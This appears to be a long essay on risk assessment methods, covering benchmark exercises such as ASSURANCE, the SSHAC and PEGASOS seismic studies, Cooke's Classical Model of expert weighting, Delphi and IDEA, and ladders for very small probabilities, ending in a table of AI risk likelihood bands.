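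By contrast, the reviewers thought the department had overstated the risk from natural hazards. For earthquakes, it had used the frequency of slow, one-second shaking, although a low building is more vulnerable to faster vibration. The reviewers estimated that this alone might have inflated the earthquake hazard by a factor of 20. The department had also assumed that any tornado above a certain wind speed would release all the available virus. These errors partly offset the optimism about staff, so the estimate of total risk could be more accurate than the breakdown by cause. A manager who relied on that breakdown might strengthen the walls when training would prevent more releases.

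The National Research Council judged the assessment an inadequate basis for estimating the laboratory's risks, though it thought the design plans seemed sound. In many places its reviewers couldn't verify the results because the methods and data were unclear. Their summary gives no estimate to replace the 0.11%. Peer review often has this limitation, because finding a mistake takes much less work than repeating the analysis without it.

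### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Some repeat assessments happen by accident, as with the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas and the Callaway plant in Missouri, which share a design. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says some events were reported to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the reactor core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Part of the difference might be real, because the plants' sites and procedures may differ. Ruling that out requires several teams to analyse the same plant.

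European researchers organised several such benchmark exercises. One, on an ammonia store, aimed partly to find the origin and size of the uncertainties, according to its record in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The best documented is ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six countries, including a British regulator, an Italian university and several research institutes, analysed an ammonia plant with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams had the same documents and could question the plant's staff.

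Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the seven teams' results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002). All the teams had identified the most important hazards, although their lists differed in detail. Six then calculated how often each accident would happen. The seventh instead counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

The six sets of frequencies were far apart, partly because the teams had imagined different things. For a leak from the main feed pipe, one team considered 10 metres of pipe and another considered 1,000. Some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was not in use and others didn't. The organisers therefore fixed the lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked the teams to calculate again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest in each round:

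| Accident | Original assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Major leak from the feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

In the table, using the same assumptions removed nearly all the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe, but the estimates for the ship arm still differed by a factor of about 600, and those for the truck's tank moved further apart. Lauridsen and colleagues nevertheless described the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck unloading arm as the exception.

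One team's estimate explains the large spread for the truck arm. The team divided the accident into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves by accident, a faulty flange and a badly made connection. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the ratio would be 40. But its estimate was not necessarily the worst, because its list of causes was more detailed than a single published failure rate. A more complete model can require more guesses, but leaving out a cause amounts to guessing that its frequency is zero.

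Estimates of the consequences also varied. The teams disagreed about what a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed that all the ammonia would enter the air at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof would break. In still weather, estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. For a ship's tank leaking onto water, the science itself was unsettled, and the share of ammonia the teams expected to evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

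These differences would matter to anyone deciding where to allow houses. If a pressurised tank ruptured, the lethal zone would extend 570 metres according to one team's results and 3,800 metres according to another's. The area where a resident would face at least a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death had an average radius of 125 to 1,310 metres, depending on the team. The 1 in a million boundary varied less, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

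The six teams agreed much more closely on rankings. In the first round, all of them put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and they largely agreed on the most likely ones. But when one team recalculated the truck tank under the common assumptions, its estimate rose more than 600-fold, and the accident was no longer its least likely. The seventh team's ranking was very different, mainly because the team had counted safeguards without asking how reliable each one was.

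The organisers could measure the disagreement about parameters but could not separate model uncertainty from scenario uncertainty, because the teams had divided the plant into different events. They proposed a further category, "operational" uncertainty, for differences that come from analysts' choices rather than gaps in science. These choices include which database to use, how to interpret a vague scenario and how cautious to be. In one case, two teams took failure rates for the refrigerated tank from the same source, but their rates differed by a factor of 50.

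Analysts seldom include this kind of uncertainty in their error ranges, because each team makes its own choices only once. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of engineered systems in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A benchmark exercise like this directly shows the kind of overconfidence that the Lewis committee had inferred from the methods in one study.

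### The SSHAC procedure

Earthquake analysts faced a similar problem with the two sets of American studies whose medians were close but whose means were very different. American agencies and the electricity industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out what had gone wrong. In 1997 the committee blamed much of the disagreement on how the studies had used experts. It proposed a common procedure, which is the earthquake method that the National Academies reviewed.

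The aim of a SSHAC study is to represent the views of the informed technical community. That means the centre, body and range of the opinions that qualified specialists would hold if they had all studied the evidence for the site. No such group exists for most sites, so the analysts have to work out what it would think. The procedure separates the jobs involved:

- A **proponent** argues for a particular model, and a **resource expert** supplies data or specialist knowledge.
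- An **evaluator** weighs all the credible models impartially, including any that he or she helped to develop.
- An **integrator** combines the evaluations into a distribution that represents the wider community.
- A **participatory reviewer** follows the study while it is under way and can object before the analysts have finished.

One person may have more than one of these jobs, but should make clear which one they are doing. A scientist who has spent years developing a ground-motion model can argue for it as a proponent, but has to weigh competing models fairly when acting as an evaluator.

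The four levels differ in how many people take part and how they interact:

| Level | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the published evidence and estimates the community's range of views |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate the evidence |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators make their own assessments after such debates, and a facilitator helps to combine them |

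Levels 3 and 4 cost much more and suit important or disputed sites. In the ASSURANCE benchmark exercise, the teams produced their estimates separately, so the spread showed how much their choices mattered. SSHAC evaluators instead share data and criticise one another, which should remove misunderstandings like those over the length of the ammonia pipe. However, any agreement they then reach is partly a result of hearing the same arguments.

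Participatory review involves a similar compromise. Reviewers who attend the workshops can correct mistakes while they are still easy to fix, whereas the Lewis committee began its review two years after publication. But reviewers who help shape a study may become attached to it, so a regulator may still want someone else to read the final report.

### The dispute over PEGASOS

The Swiss nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, asked the country's plants to update their earthquake studies. The plants' association chose level 4 for the project, named PEGASOS, which ran from 2001 to 2004 (Studer, *Site Amplification Studies for NPP Sites in Switzerland*). The final report, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004), gave a higher estimate of the hazard than earlier studies had.

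Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, objected to both the method and the results. In *Consistent Reliability between Siting and Design* (2005), he argued that a hazard study should pass tests against experience before anyone uses it. He also wanted analysts to include an uncertainty only if data from the region supported it. Engineers already design nuclear plants with large safety margins, which he estimated at a factor of 3 to 10 beyond ordinary buildings. He thought adding margins for "subjectively sensed" uncertainties would count caution twice.

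One of his tests compares a study of a European site with a simple model that places the San Andreas fault near the site and the earthquake activity of southern California around it. If the study covers a region quieter than California but predicts stronger shaking than the model for a 10,000-year period, it fails. Another test checks historical records for the level of shaking that the study predicts about once in 1,000 years. The study fails this test if nobody has ever observed shaking that strong at the site.

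Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, replied that these exercises were simply other hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions. In their view, the exercises validated nothing, and their different answers had no particular significance. They also thought that Klügel had misunderstood the role of uncertainty in hazard analysis, and complained that his attack had appeared before the public could read the PEGASOS report.

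They had a point about the tests. If strong shaking arrives at random about once in 1,000 years, the chance of seeing it in a 1,000-year record is 63%, so a correct study would fail the historical test 37% of the time. Klügel gave the chance as about 89%, which would require a complete record of about 2,200 years. The California test is also weaker than it looks, because a simple model with a single formula for ground motion leaves out much of the uncertainty that PEGASOS was meant to include, and wider uncertainty tends to raise the mean.

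Klügel's demand for some kind of test is harder to dismiss. A SSHAC study could represent the informed community's views perfectly and still be wrong, because the community itself can be wrong, as the 2011 earthquake off north-east Japan showed. His rule about local data is flawed, however. Regions with few strong earthquakes have little data to support any uncertainty, so the rule would allow analysts the least uncertainty in the regions they know least about.

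Both sides also had a stake in the outcome. Klügel worked for a plant that would have to show it could withstand the new hazard, and three signatories of the reply, Abrahamson, Coppersmith and Toro, had helped write the PEGASOS report. The exchange was therefore not an independent review, though this doesn't make either argument wrong.

The plants paid for a further study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, from 2008 to 2013. According to swissnuclear (2024), the plants' association, the project used more site data and newer earthquake science to reduce the epistemic uncertainties. Adapting ground-motion formulas to the conditions at the Swiss sites had a large effect on the results. In *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA*, Klügel (2016) described the scientists in both projects as completely independent of the plants that paid them, and said the regulator took part in the review.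 Although the study followed the most elaborate SSHAC level, the regulator, ENSI, still had to make a judgement. It then issued hazard figures from what it calls a hybrid model and required the plants to renew their safety cases, with the last part due in September 2020.

### When separate estimates agree

Agreement between assessments is weaker evidence for a number when they share the same inputs. After the ASSURANCE organisers fixed the length of the feed pipe at 10 metres, three teams gave the same frequency for a major leak, 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and a fourth gave 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. All four had started from a general failure rate of about 1 in 10 million per metre per year. Multiplying that rate by 10 metres and by the share of the year when the pipe was in use gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The teams' agreement confirms the multiplication, but all four estimates are wrong if the general rate is wrong for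 this pipe.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an assessment contains a serious error. If it doesn't, a second team will reach the same answer 80% of the time. If it does, a team with its own data and methods will reach the same wrong answer only 5% of the time, but a team using the same database will do so 60% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, agreement reduces the chance of a serious error from 20% to 1.5% if the second team used its own data and methods, but only to 16% if it used the same database. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the collider arguments, where a second argument adds little if it would fail along with the first.

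More teams don't solve the problem. If the errors of *n* equally good teams have a correlation ρ with one another, averaging their estimates is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Seven teams whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.75 independent teams, and even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two. The spread between the teams' estimates would not reveal this, because a shared mistake moves all the estimates together.

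Using different methods may help more than adding teams. In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) compared ways of estimating threats to humanity's survival, including expert surveys and fault trees. They judged each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to researchers with few resources, and its usefulness for communication and policy. They found that no method was best for every purpose, and that researchers often kept quoting estimates from poor applications of a method when better applications were possible.

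Seth Baum (2020) built on their work in a reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. He reviewed the same ten methods and found that those that are easier to use tend to give worse results. Better estimates therefore take more effort, which he argued researchers should make when a real decision depends on the probability, though this is not always the case. He also pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event has to be to count as one. Two estimates of the risk from nuclear war may differ because one is for any nuclear war and the other is for a war that ends civilisation, much as the ASSURANCE teams disagreed about what counted as a catastrophic rupture.

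Different methods can still share their most important input. An analyst might build a fault tree for the hypothetical laboratory, using a 1 in 100 chance that an escaped virus spreads, while a survey organiser asks virologists how likely an outbreak is. If the virologists have all read the paper that the 1 in 100 figure came from, the survey partly repeats the fault tree.

If two teams estimate the same frequency and their answers differ by a factor of R, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √R or more. For the truck unloading arm, the estimates differed by a factor of 14,000 even under the common assumptions, so at least one team was wrong by a factor of at least 118, if they all meant the same accident. All of the teams could be further off than that. The spread between teams is therefore a lower limit on the uncertainty, and analysts who use it as the whole error range will be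 overconfident.

Organisers can make agreement more informative by deciding in advance what the teams may share. For the hypothetical laboratory, all teams should have the same floor plans and the same definition of an outbreak, so that they answer the same question. One team could then use past laboratory infections to estimate the chance of spread, while another used data on how people meet and travel, with neither seeing the other's figures until both had finished.

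## Testing experts on questions with known answers

Comparing separate assessments shows how far apart they are, but not which one to believe. An analyst can learn more by also asking the experts questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of this kind in the late 1980s and called it the Classical Model. Analysts have used it to study the consequences of nuclear accidents, disease from contaminated food, and the volcano on the island of Montserrat.

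### How the Classical Model scores an expert

Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each uncertain quantity. For example, an expert asked how many of the next 1,000 air filters will leak might answer 10, 40 and 120. This means the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 10, a 50% chance that it is below 40 and a 95% chance that it is below 120. The values from 10 to 120 form the expert's 90% range.

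The experts use this form to answer both the calibration questions and the questions about the target quantities, which the risk estimate needs. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a calibration question from a panel on food poisoning. The experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct answer was 200.

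The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are accurate, true values should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as follows, where *N* is the number of questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true values in bin *k* and *p*ₖ is the share that should be there:

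T = 2N Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

T is zero for a perfect match. If the expert is accurate and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how much mismatch chance alone produces. The calibration score C is the probability that chance would produce a mismatch of at least T. A score near 0 means an accurate expert would very rarely do this badly.

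With ten questions, an accurate expert should have 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values in the four bins on average. Suppose that four true values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, two on each side, and the other six split evenly around the medians. Then:

T = 2 × [2 × 2 ln(2/0.5) + 2 × 3 ln(3/4.5)] = 6.2

This gives a calibration score of 0.10. If six fall outside, three on each side, the score drops to 0.002. The table adds some other patterns:

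| True values in each bin | Outside the 90% ranges | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 4, 3, 3, 0 | 4 | 11.8 | 0.008 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

The last two rows show that the score also penalises bias. In the last row, the expert's ranges contain every true value, but all ten medians are too low.

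An expert whose 90% ranges miss four answers in ten scores 0.10, although an accurate expert would miss four or more only 1.3% of the time. The score is higher than 1.3% partly because it allows for every kind of mismatch, not just too many misses, and partly because the chi-square distribution is a rough approximation with so few questions. The exact score is about 0.06.

### From scores to weights

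An expert could score well on calibration by giving the same well-chosen but very wide ranges as everybody else. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the interval from the lowest to the highest value that anyone gave, including the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this interval that lies in the expert's bin *k*, the information score is the average over all questions of:

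Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

For example, if the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15, about twice as much.

The weight is the product of the two scores, unless calibration falls below a cut-off α:

*w* = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Besides removing poor performers, the cut-off ensures that experts can get the highest average score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information scores.

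Suppose three experts have two, four and six misses, as in the first three rows of the table, and information scores of 0.55, 1.15 and 1.76. Without a cut-off, their weights are 79%, 20% and 0.6%. The third expert's ranges are a quarter as wide as the first's, but this adds very little to the third expert's weight, because calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds and information scores by factors of two or three. Cooke intended calibration to dominate the weights.

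The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can badly misrepresent their views. In a hypothetical example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, whereas averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both original ranges.

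### Choosing the questions

Calibration questions should come from the experts' own field, and the experts should not be able to look up or remember the answers. Cooke and colleagues suggest first describing an experiment that would measure the target quantity, even if nobody could carry it out. This often brings to mind a similar measurement that someone has made but not published. They also recommend including a subject specialist on the analysis team. They report that one panel on ice sheets spent longer agreeing on the best questions than producing them.

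For the hypothetical laboratory, the analyst might ask experts how many filters failed at other laboratories last year, how long staff took to report broken containers, and how many relatives of infected hospital workers caught the virus from them. Answers to the first two questions are easier to find, but the third is closest to the quantity that matters most, the chance that an escaped virus spreads.

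Panels usually answer about ten calibration questions, which is enough to separate an accurate expert from a very overconfident one, but not to rank two fairly good experts reliably. Hanea and Nane describe the method as "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Analysts can use the same questions to score computer models, including language models used as experts, though a model's training data may include the answers.

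### Most experts fail, but their average does not

Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, scored 530 experts from 49 panels. Only 27% had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold. The main problem was overconfidence, as far too many true values fell outside the experts' ranges. On two other standard tests, which penalise overconfidence less, 58% and 62% of the same experts passed. The pass rate therefore depends on how much weight the test gives to extreme values, but these values matter a great deal in estimates of catastrophic risk.

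Averaging the experts' probability distributions corrects much of their overconfidence, even without weighting the experts by performance. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with 4 to 21 experts each. The equally weighted average had a calibration score above 0.05 in 32 of them. When overconfident experts disagree, the average of their distributions is wide enough to contain most of the true values. Averaging their percentiles instead loses this benefit, and the calibration score for that method did not exceed 0.05 in 18 of the studies.

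Performance weights passed in 31 studies, so they did not make the combined forecast more reliable by this standard. Their main advantage was a higher information score, about twice that of equal weights on new questions.

Cooke and colleagues also compared the errors of single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance weights. These ratios mean that the errors fell by 32% and 39%, not by the 46% and 65% that Cooke and colleagues report. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and averaging the distributions, which an organiser can do without calibration questions.

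### Performance weights on new questions

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes early comparisons of performance weights with equal weights because they scored the combined forecasts on the same questions that had set the performance weights, and with the same formula. Colson and Cooke's results show how much reusing the questions matters. On the questions that set the weights, the product of calibration and information was on average 3.4 times as high for performance weights as for equal weights. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test the result, and averaged the scores over every possible split, the advantage fell to a factor of 1.4.

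Performance weights still did better in most studies, and Cooke and colleagues found the same after adding 16 more:

| | Colson and Cooke | Cooke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 33 | 49 |
| Experts | 320 | 530 |
| Calibration questions | 369 | 580 |
| Studies in which performance weights scored higher on new questions | 26 | 42 |
| Average ratio of scores on new questions | 1.4 | 1.6 |

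If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 26 of 33 comparisons only about once in 1,500 tries. But equal weights were better calibrated on new questions. In the larger collection, their average calibration score was 0.54, compared with 0.43 for performance weights, and a perfectly accurate forecaster should average about 0.5. Performance weights scored higher overall because their forecasts were more informative.

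The comparison probably gives information too much influence. With ten questions, an 80% split leaves two for the test. A forecaster whose ranges miss half the true values gets a calibration score of about 0.01 on ten questions, but 0.19 on two. Colson and Cooke argue that the weaker test applies equally to both methods and so does not affect the ratio of their scores. But a weaker test shrinks differences in calibration and not differences in information, which favours the forecast with the narrower ranges.

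Other measures also favour performance weights, but the evidence is weaker. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions on new questions. Those predictions came from repeatedly splitting the questions in just 62 studies, so their number overstates the strength of the evidence. Rongen and colleagues found that performance weights did better on four of five measures of accuracy, though only on the questions used to set the weights.

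Smaller tests had given mixed results. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on larger samples and found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in the next.

Cooke replied that removing one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted the tosses, each gets half the weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect,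 so the forecast is always tilted away from the removed result. This bias also works against performance weights in the 80% splits, so it can't explain why they did well there.

Results also vary between panels. In a study of surgical procedures, called San Diego in the data, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every size of split. Colson and Cooke found that such differences were not explained by the number of experts or questions. They depended mostly on whether the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert, since performance weights often give nearly all the weight to one or two people. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts could use equal weights when performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them. The rule is sensible, but a single study's two or three test questions will often be too few to apply it with confidence.

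### Skill, luck and related questions

Weighting makes sense only if experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they do by shuffling each panel's answers 1,000 times. For a panel of 15, they assigned the 15 answers to each question at random to 15 imaginary experts. If the real experts differed only through luck, the shuffled panels should look much like the real one. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

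That is strong evidence that some people answered consistently better than others within a session, but the questions in a session are often related. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, one for each region of the world. A worldwide surge in attacks could raise all eight counts, and an expert who failed to foresee it would seem to have made eight separate mistakes.

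*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three such studies held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A simple correction is to divide T by the ratio of the actual number of questions to the equivalent number of independent ones. For the expert with six misses in ten, a ratio of 2 would reduce T from 15.0 to 7.5 and raise the calibration score from 0.002 to 0.06.

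Calleo applied the same correction to 453 experts in 45 published studies. Without it, 75% scored below 0.05, compared with 53% when a ratio of 2 was used for every study. Overconfidence is therefore still widespread, but the evidence against any one expert may be much weaker than the score suggests. Calleo's estimates of the ratio are uncertain. In the study of political violence, the 21 questions could count as 8 to 15 independent ones, depending on how the analyst describes the links between them.

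Cooke had already written in his 2016 supplement that independence is something the client wants from experts, not an assumption about how they think, because a good expert should not need to learn from the answers to earlier questions. This does not fully answer Calleo, who showed that even the most skilled expert can give the right probabilities for every question and still fail when one surprise affects many answers at once.

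Related questions also weaken the evidence for performance weights. If four questions about terrorist attacks set the weights and four others test them, an expert who happened to predict a surge correctly does well on both sets. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same set.

However, correcting the scores did not improve the forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse, because the experts whose original scores were too low were mostly poor forecasters anyway. Without the optimised cut-off, performance weights reduced errors on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights, but with it they reduced errors little or not at all. Analysts using performance weights would therefore do well to compare them with a version that spreads the weight more widely.

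### Whether the questions are relevant

Even a fair test on calibration questions may reveal little about an expert's knowledge of the target question. Someone who knows how often filters leak may know nothing about how a virus spreads. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned using calibration questions to weight experts. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of their reservations. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe also pointed out that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

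A reply, also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that this evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. The critics' rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), states in its subtitle that only experimental evidence will settle whether the weights are useful.

The public data cover hundreds of real experts in their own fields, which few experiments could match. But nearly all the data concern calibration questions, because analysts seldom learn the true values of the targets, the unknown quantities a study is meant to estimate. Cooke also co-wrote all three large analyses described above. The best test would use targets whose values became known later, such as equipment failure rates or the number of infections in a coming season.

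Until such tests exist, the case for performance weights depends on how closely the questions with known answers resemble the one the experts are asked to estimate. The case is strong if experts are estimating next year's filter failures and were tested on past failures. If they are estimating the chance that a new virus spreads, the questions are much less similar, so equal weights are easier to defend and the analyst should at least report the results from both methods.

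### Discussion between experts

The Classical Model combines experts' judgements by formula and doesn't require the experts to talk to each other. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange arguments without meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously. The organiser returns a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. The process repeats until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or confident person to dominate the group.

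In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed trials of the method. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of independent answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi groups did better than other structured procedures. Many of the trials used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists estimating rare accidents.

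The IDEA protocol combines private estimates with open discussion. Its name stands for four steps:

1. **Investigate.** The experts study the question on their own and give a first private estimate, usually a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth.
2. **Discuss.** They see everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator helps them compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question.
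3. **Estimate.** They give a second private estimate and do not have to agree.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second estimates, with equal weights or performance weights.

Organisers often average the experts' percentiles in the last step. Slides titled *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* acknowledge that this makes the result more informative but also overconfident, and treat the choice of method as a value judgement. For estimates of catastrophic risk, averaging the distributions is usually better, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the outcomes that matter most.

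In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol by asking 76 participants, randomly assigned to eight groups, to predict 14 events at Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They scored the answers once the events had happened. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than individual answers, and both improved in the second round. Because the same people answered twice, some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt itself rather than the discussion.

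Discussion is most likely to help when experts have read the question differently, like the teams at the ammonia plant that assumed different lengths of pipe. But discussion can also make experts' errors more alike, which can make the group's average less accurate even if each expert improves. Suppose five experts each have a typical error of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Their average has a typical error of 0.60. If discussion reduces each expert's typical error to 0.8 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the typical error of the average rises to 0.66.

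An organiser can check for this by asking the calibration questions in both rounds and scoring the combined answers before and after the discussion. Keeping the first estimates also records how far the experts disagreed before they influenced one another.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that there is broad agreement that structured groups reduce bias, but continuing disagreement about how experts should interact and how organisers should combine their answers. Organisers can use both discussion to correct misunderstandings and calibration questions to check whether the final ranges are still too narrow.

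### Which layers the questions can test

Hanea and colleagues say experts usually estimate the parameters of a model. Calibration questions suit that task best. If the laboratory's experts give ranges for leak rates, broken seals and reporting delays, the analyst can compare those ranges with inspection records. The analyst cannot use a short list of questions to check estimates of very small probabilities.

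Testing an expert's choice of model is harder but sometimes possible. To compare the laboratory's two transmission models, the analyst could ask experts how many of 100 patients in a past outbreak infected nobody. The answer should be 0 if everybody infects exactly two people, but about 90 under the other model, so an expert who believed the wrong model would probably be far off. But once the analyst has the outbreak data, it makes more sense to use them to revise the models' weights directly than to infer the right model from an expert's score.

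Missing scenarios are the hardest to test for. An analyst could ask how many of the next 50 reported accidents at similar laboratories will have a cause that is not on the event tree. A surprisingly high number would suggest that the tree is incomplete, but this test would mostly reveal common accidents, not the rare ones that lead to outbreaks. A panel could also answer every question about filters, seals and containers correctly and still miss most of the risk, because those questions do not cover a worker who carries the virus home.

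## Reference points for very small probabilities

Ten or twenty calibration questions can show that an expert's ranges are too narrow, but they can't show that an expert who says "1 in a million" is wrong when the true probability is 1 in 10,000. A record with no events is consistent with very different rates. The chance of seeing no events in 1,000 independent trials is 37% if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 90% if it is 1 in 10,000.

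Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without an event, because the chance of seeing no events in that many trials if the rate were *p* is about e⁻³, or 5%. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if one event occurs. Testing the hypothetical laboratory against its limit of 10 outbreaks per million years would take 300,000 years without an outbreak, added up over many similar laboratories.

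Ordinary scoring rules also barely reward accuracy on very small probabilities. The Brier score, one of the most common, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over 1,000 events that don't happen, a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 every time gets a total penalty of 0.001, and one who says 1 in a million gets practically none. If both also forecast an election, and one gives the eventual winner a 60% chance and the other 70%, their scores on that one question differ by 0.07, about 70 times the difference from all 1,000 events.

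Forecasting tournaments have the same limitation. Replying to critics who thought tournaments a poor guide to extreme events, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) said the organisers wanted to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, never to assess extreme events. That aim required questions that could be resolved quickly. When an estimate can't be scored, analysts usually compare the unknown probability with events whose frequency is known or well bounded.

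### Ladders and logarithms

A risk ladder lists hazards in order of probability, and people choose the rung where a new risk belongs. An ordinary scale leaves too little room for very small probabilities, since on a ten-centimetre line from 0 to 100%, everything below 1% falls within the first millimetre. A magnified scale enlarges that end of the line, while a logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same length.

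*The Improbability Scale* proposes a logarithmic scale for public use, defined as IS = −log₁₀(*p*). A certain event scores 0, and each additional point divides the probability by ten. Being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4, being dealt a royal flush in the next five-card hand scores 5.8, and winning a Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The laboratory's 62 outbreaks per million years would score 4.2.

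The scale's list of events also includes two safety goals for the Space Shuttle, at 4.0 and 6.0. These are poor reference points because a goal is only what somebody hoped to achieve.

### Nine bands for AI risks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use a ladder with nine likelihood levels as part of a wider method. They chose broad bands because assessors of new AI systems seldom have the data to support a precise figure. Each band comes with two everyday examples. The table gives one for each, with its actual probability where simple arithmetic supplies it:

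| Level | Range | Reference example | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | Rolling a six | 1 in 6 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Double six three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 |
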